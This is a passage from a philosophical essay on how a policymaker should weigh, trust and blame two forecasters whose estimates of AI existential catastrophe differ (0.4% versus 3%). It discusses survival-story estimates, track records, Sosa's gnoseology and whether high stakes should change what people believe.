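A reliabilist who still wants to apply the standard could look for track records on closely related questions. Asteroids are the encouraging example, because the astronomers' method has a track record even though there is none for predicting an asteroid catastrophe.

Something similar might work for parts of the AI question. Cappelen and his co-authors list "survival stories", ways humanity might survive, such as progress stalling or people banning dangerous systems. To get the chance of doom, one estimates the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiplies these chances. With four stories that each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

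*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) objects that this method may overestimate the risk by overlooking stories. It suggests that the list neglects futures with many superhuman AI systems. If we added a fifth story in which rival systems keep one another in check, and gave it a 50% chance of failing, the answer would drop to about 3%. Ben multiplies the probabilities of the steps on the way to disaster, so he underestimates the risk when he overlooks a route. An analyst who used both methods would have a rough range, and a large gap between the two answers would be a sign that one of the lists was incomplete.

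Narayanan and Kapoor accept track records for AI milestones because those events are neither unique nor rare. But they warn that forecasters often define milestones too narrowly to be useful. Metaculus forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 96% chance of arriving before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results. Hickman would also use such records to judge people's views on catastrophe. She argues that someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress doesn't understand well what drives it, and that we should trust them less when they call AI all hype.

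Objectors will say that this only moves the generality problem, because somebody still has to decide which questions are close enough.

The best reply is that a forecaster's record on related questions can count as evidence without being decisive. Repeated underestimates of AI progress should count against a forecaster whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress. Correct forecasts of progress are weaker evidence that a forecaster can judge whether AI will remain under control.

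Communities could also earn trust by how they work, but the study of existential risk has not yet done enough to earn much. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's methods are "not yet fit for purpose", its definitions are unclear, and it lacks comprehensive tools for assessing risk. Researchers can fix these faults, and outsiders can check whether they have, which is not possible with the probability of extinction.

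### Using each standard for its own purpose

Some of the conflict disappears if the minister judges whom to trust by their reliability and whom to blame by their behavior. Goldman distinguishes strong from weak justification in roughly the same way, separating reliability from mere blamelessness.

According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, in 2015 Sosa made a different distinction, between "gnoseology", which judges beliefs as attempts to reach the truth, and "intellectual ethics", which covers questions such as which inquiries a person should take up. Someone might know to the highest standard how many tiles are on her bathroom wall and still have wasted her afternoon counting them. This distinction lets us say that Ben was right to spend two years on AI without saying that his 3% is a good estimate, or that Ana's forecast was skilful but she should have been working on something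 else.

Neither distinction exactly matches the one between trust and blame. Sosa counts answering a question beyond one's competence as a defect in the attempt itself, so Ana's readiness to say 0.4% is a matter for gnoseology, though we may also blame her for it. Blame depends partly on reliability, because we fault people for using methods they could have found out were unreliable.

A more practical objection is that the minister still has no evidence about who is reliable on catastrophe, so telling her to trust reliable people does not help her choose whom to trust. The reply is that she has learned how far she can rely on the numbers. She should not let a large decision depend on whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%, and she can use people's care and their records on similar questions only as weak evidence of reliability. Of the four approaches, this one seems the best because it does not require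 anyone to equate diligence with accuracy.

### Do high stakes change what we should believe?

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. This argument is about what to do, and it gives no reason to raise an estimate of that chance from 0.4% to 1%.

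The minister can see this by working out how much a precaution is worth. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that some precaution would halve its probability. On Ana's figure, the precaution prevents 0.2% of $10 trillion in expected losses, or $20 billion. On Ben's, it prevents 1.5%, or $150 billion. If it costs $5 billion, both analysts should support it, and if it costs $200 billion, neither should. It matters who is right only if the cost is between $20 billion and $150 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. That is stricter than necessary, because the $5 billion precaution is worth buying on both analysts' figures, even though it would achieve nothing if there were no risk.

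Some philosophers think that stakes affect whether a belief is justified. A driver who glances at her fuel gauge may be justified in believing that she has enough petrol to reach the shops, but not that she has enough to cross a desert, even if the gauge supports both beliefs equally well. We don't need to say this if we describe her confidence as a probability, because she can be 98% sure in both cases and fill the tank only before the desert.

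Thorstad makes a related complaint in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He accuses some longtermists, who think that influencing the very distant future is a moral priority, of assigning 1% to a dramatic claim and then relying on the enormous stakes to make their case. His counterexample is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. This would be dreadful, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A claim's importance does not justify giving it a 1% chance. He adds that these probabilities multiply, so a case that needs four independent claims at 1% each has a one in 100 million chance of being right.

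Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher Thorstad had criticized, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had meant only that a hypothesis can be improbable and still dominate a decision, so calling the evidence "inconclusive" is no reason to drop it. Thorstad is right that large stakes cannot establish how probable a hypothesis is, but a small probability that does have support can be enough to act on, as Yetter-Chappell says. Thorstad's carols are also less of a threat to Ben than to longtermists, because Ben's case is about this century and does not need any claims about the next million years.

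### What to do about Ana and Ben

The four approaches give the minister different advice.

| Approach | Whom to consult | Whom to fault | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the numbers | Neither about the probability, though Ana may be worth asking about AI milestones | Either, if they present a guess as a finding | What reasons they could give a sceptic |
| Going by care | Ben, if his two years included the best opposing arguments | Ana, if she stopped out of boredom | Why an hour was enough, and what Ben did with objections |
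| Looking for reliability nearby | Whoever does better on questions about AI systems and their accidents | Neither until the results are in | Forecasts that will resolve within two years |
| Each standard for its own purpose | Both, without relying on either figure | Ana for her precision, and Ben if he never tested his method | All of the above, and how each figure would change |

On the last approach, Ana is at fault for giving 0.4% after an hour without calling it a guess, even if the figure turns out to be right. The minister shares the blame if she demanded a figure by lunchtime. Ben is still open to criticism despite his two years of work. He had time to try his method on older technologies, and if he never did, he was less careful than his hours suggest.

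The minister should also ask both of them what their figures assume about precautions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the risk from an asteroid looks lower if we assume that people would deflect it, but that nobody could use the lower figure as a reason not to deflect it. If Ana's 0.4% assumes that governments will regulate AI well, the minister cannot cite it as a reason to do nothing.

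Then she can borrow Hickman's idea and ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose she asks about an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day within two years. Ana gives it a 10% chance and says it would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 2%. Ben gives it a 50% chance and says it would raise his to 4%. To be consistent, Ana must lower her estimate to about 0.2% if there is no attack, and Ben must lower his to 2%.

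If the attack happens, Ben will have given it five times the probability that Ana did, and their revised estimates of catastrophe will be only a factor of two apart. If it doesn't, Ana will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability that Ben did, and the gap between their estimates will widen to a factor of nine. Either result will be better evidence of how well they judge cyberattacks than of how well they judge catastrophes. But if the minister gets the numbers in writing now, she will know whether each of them revises as promised.
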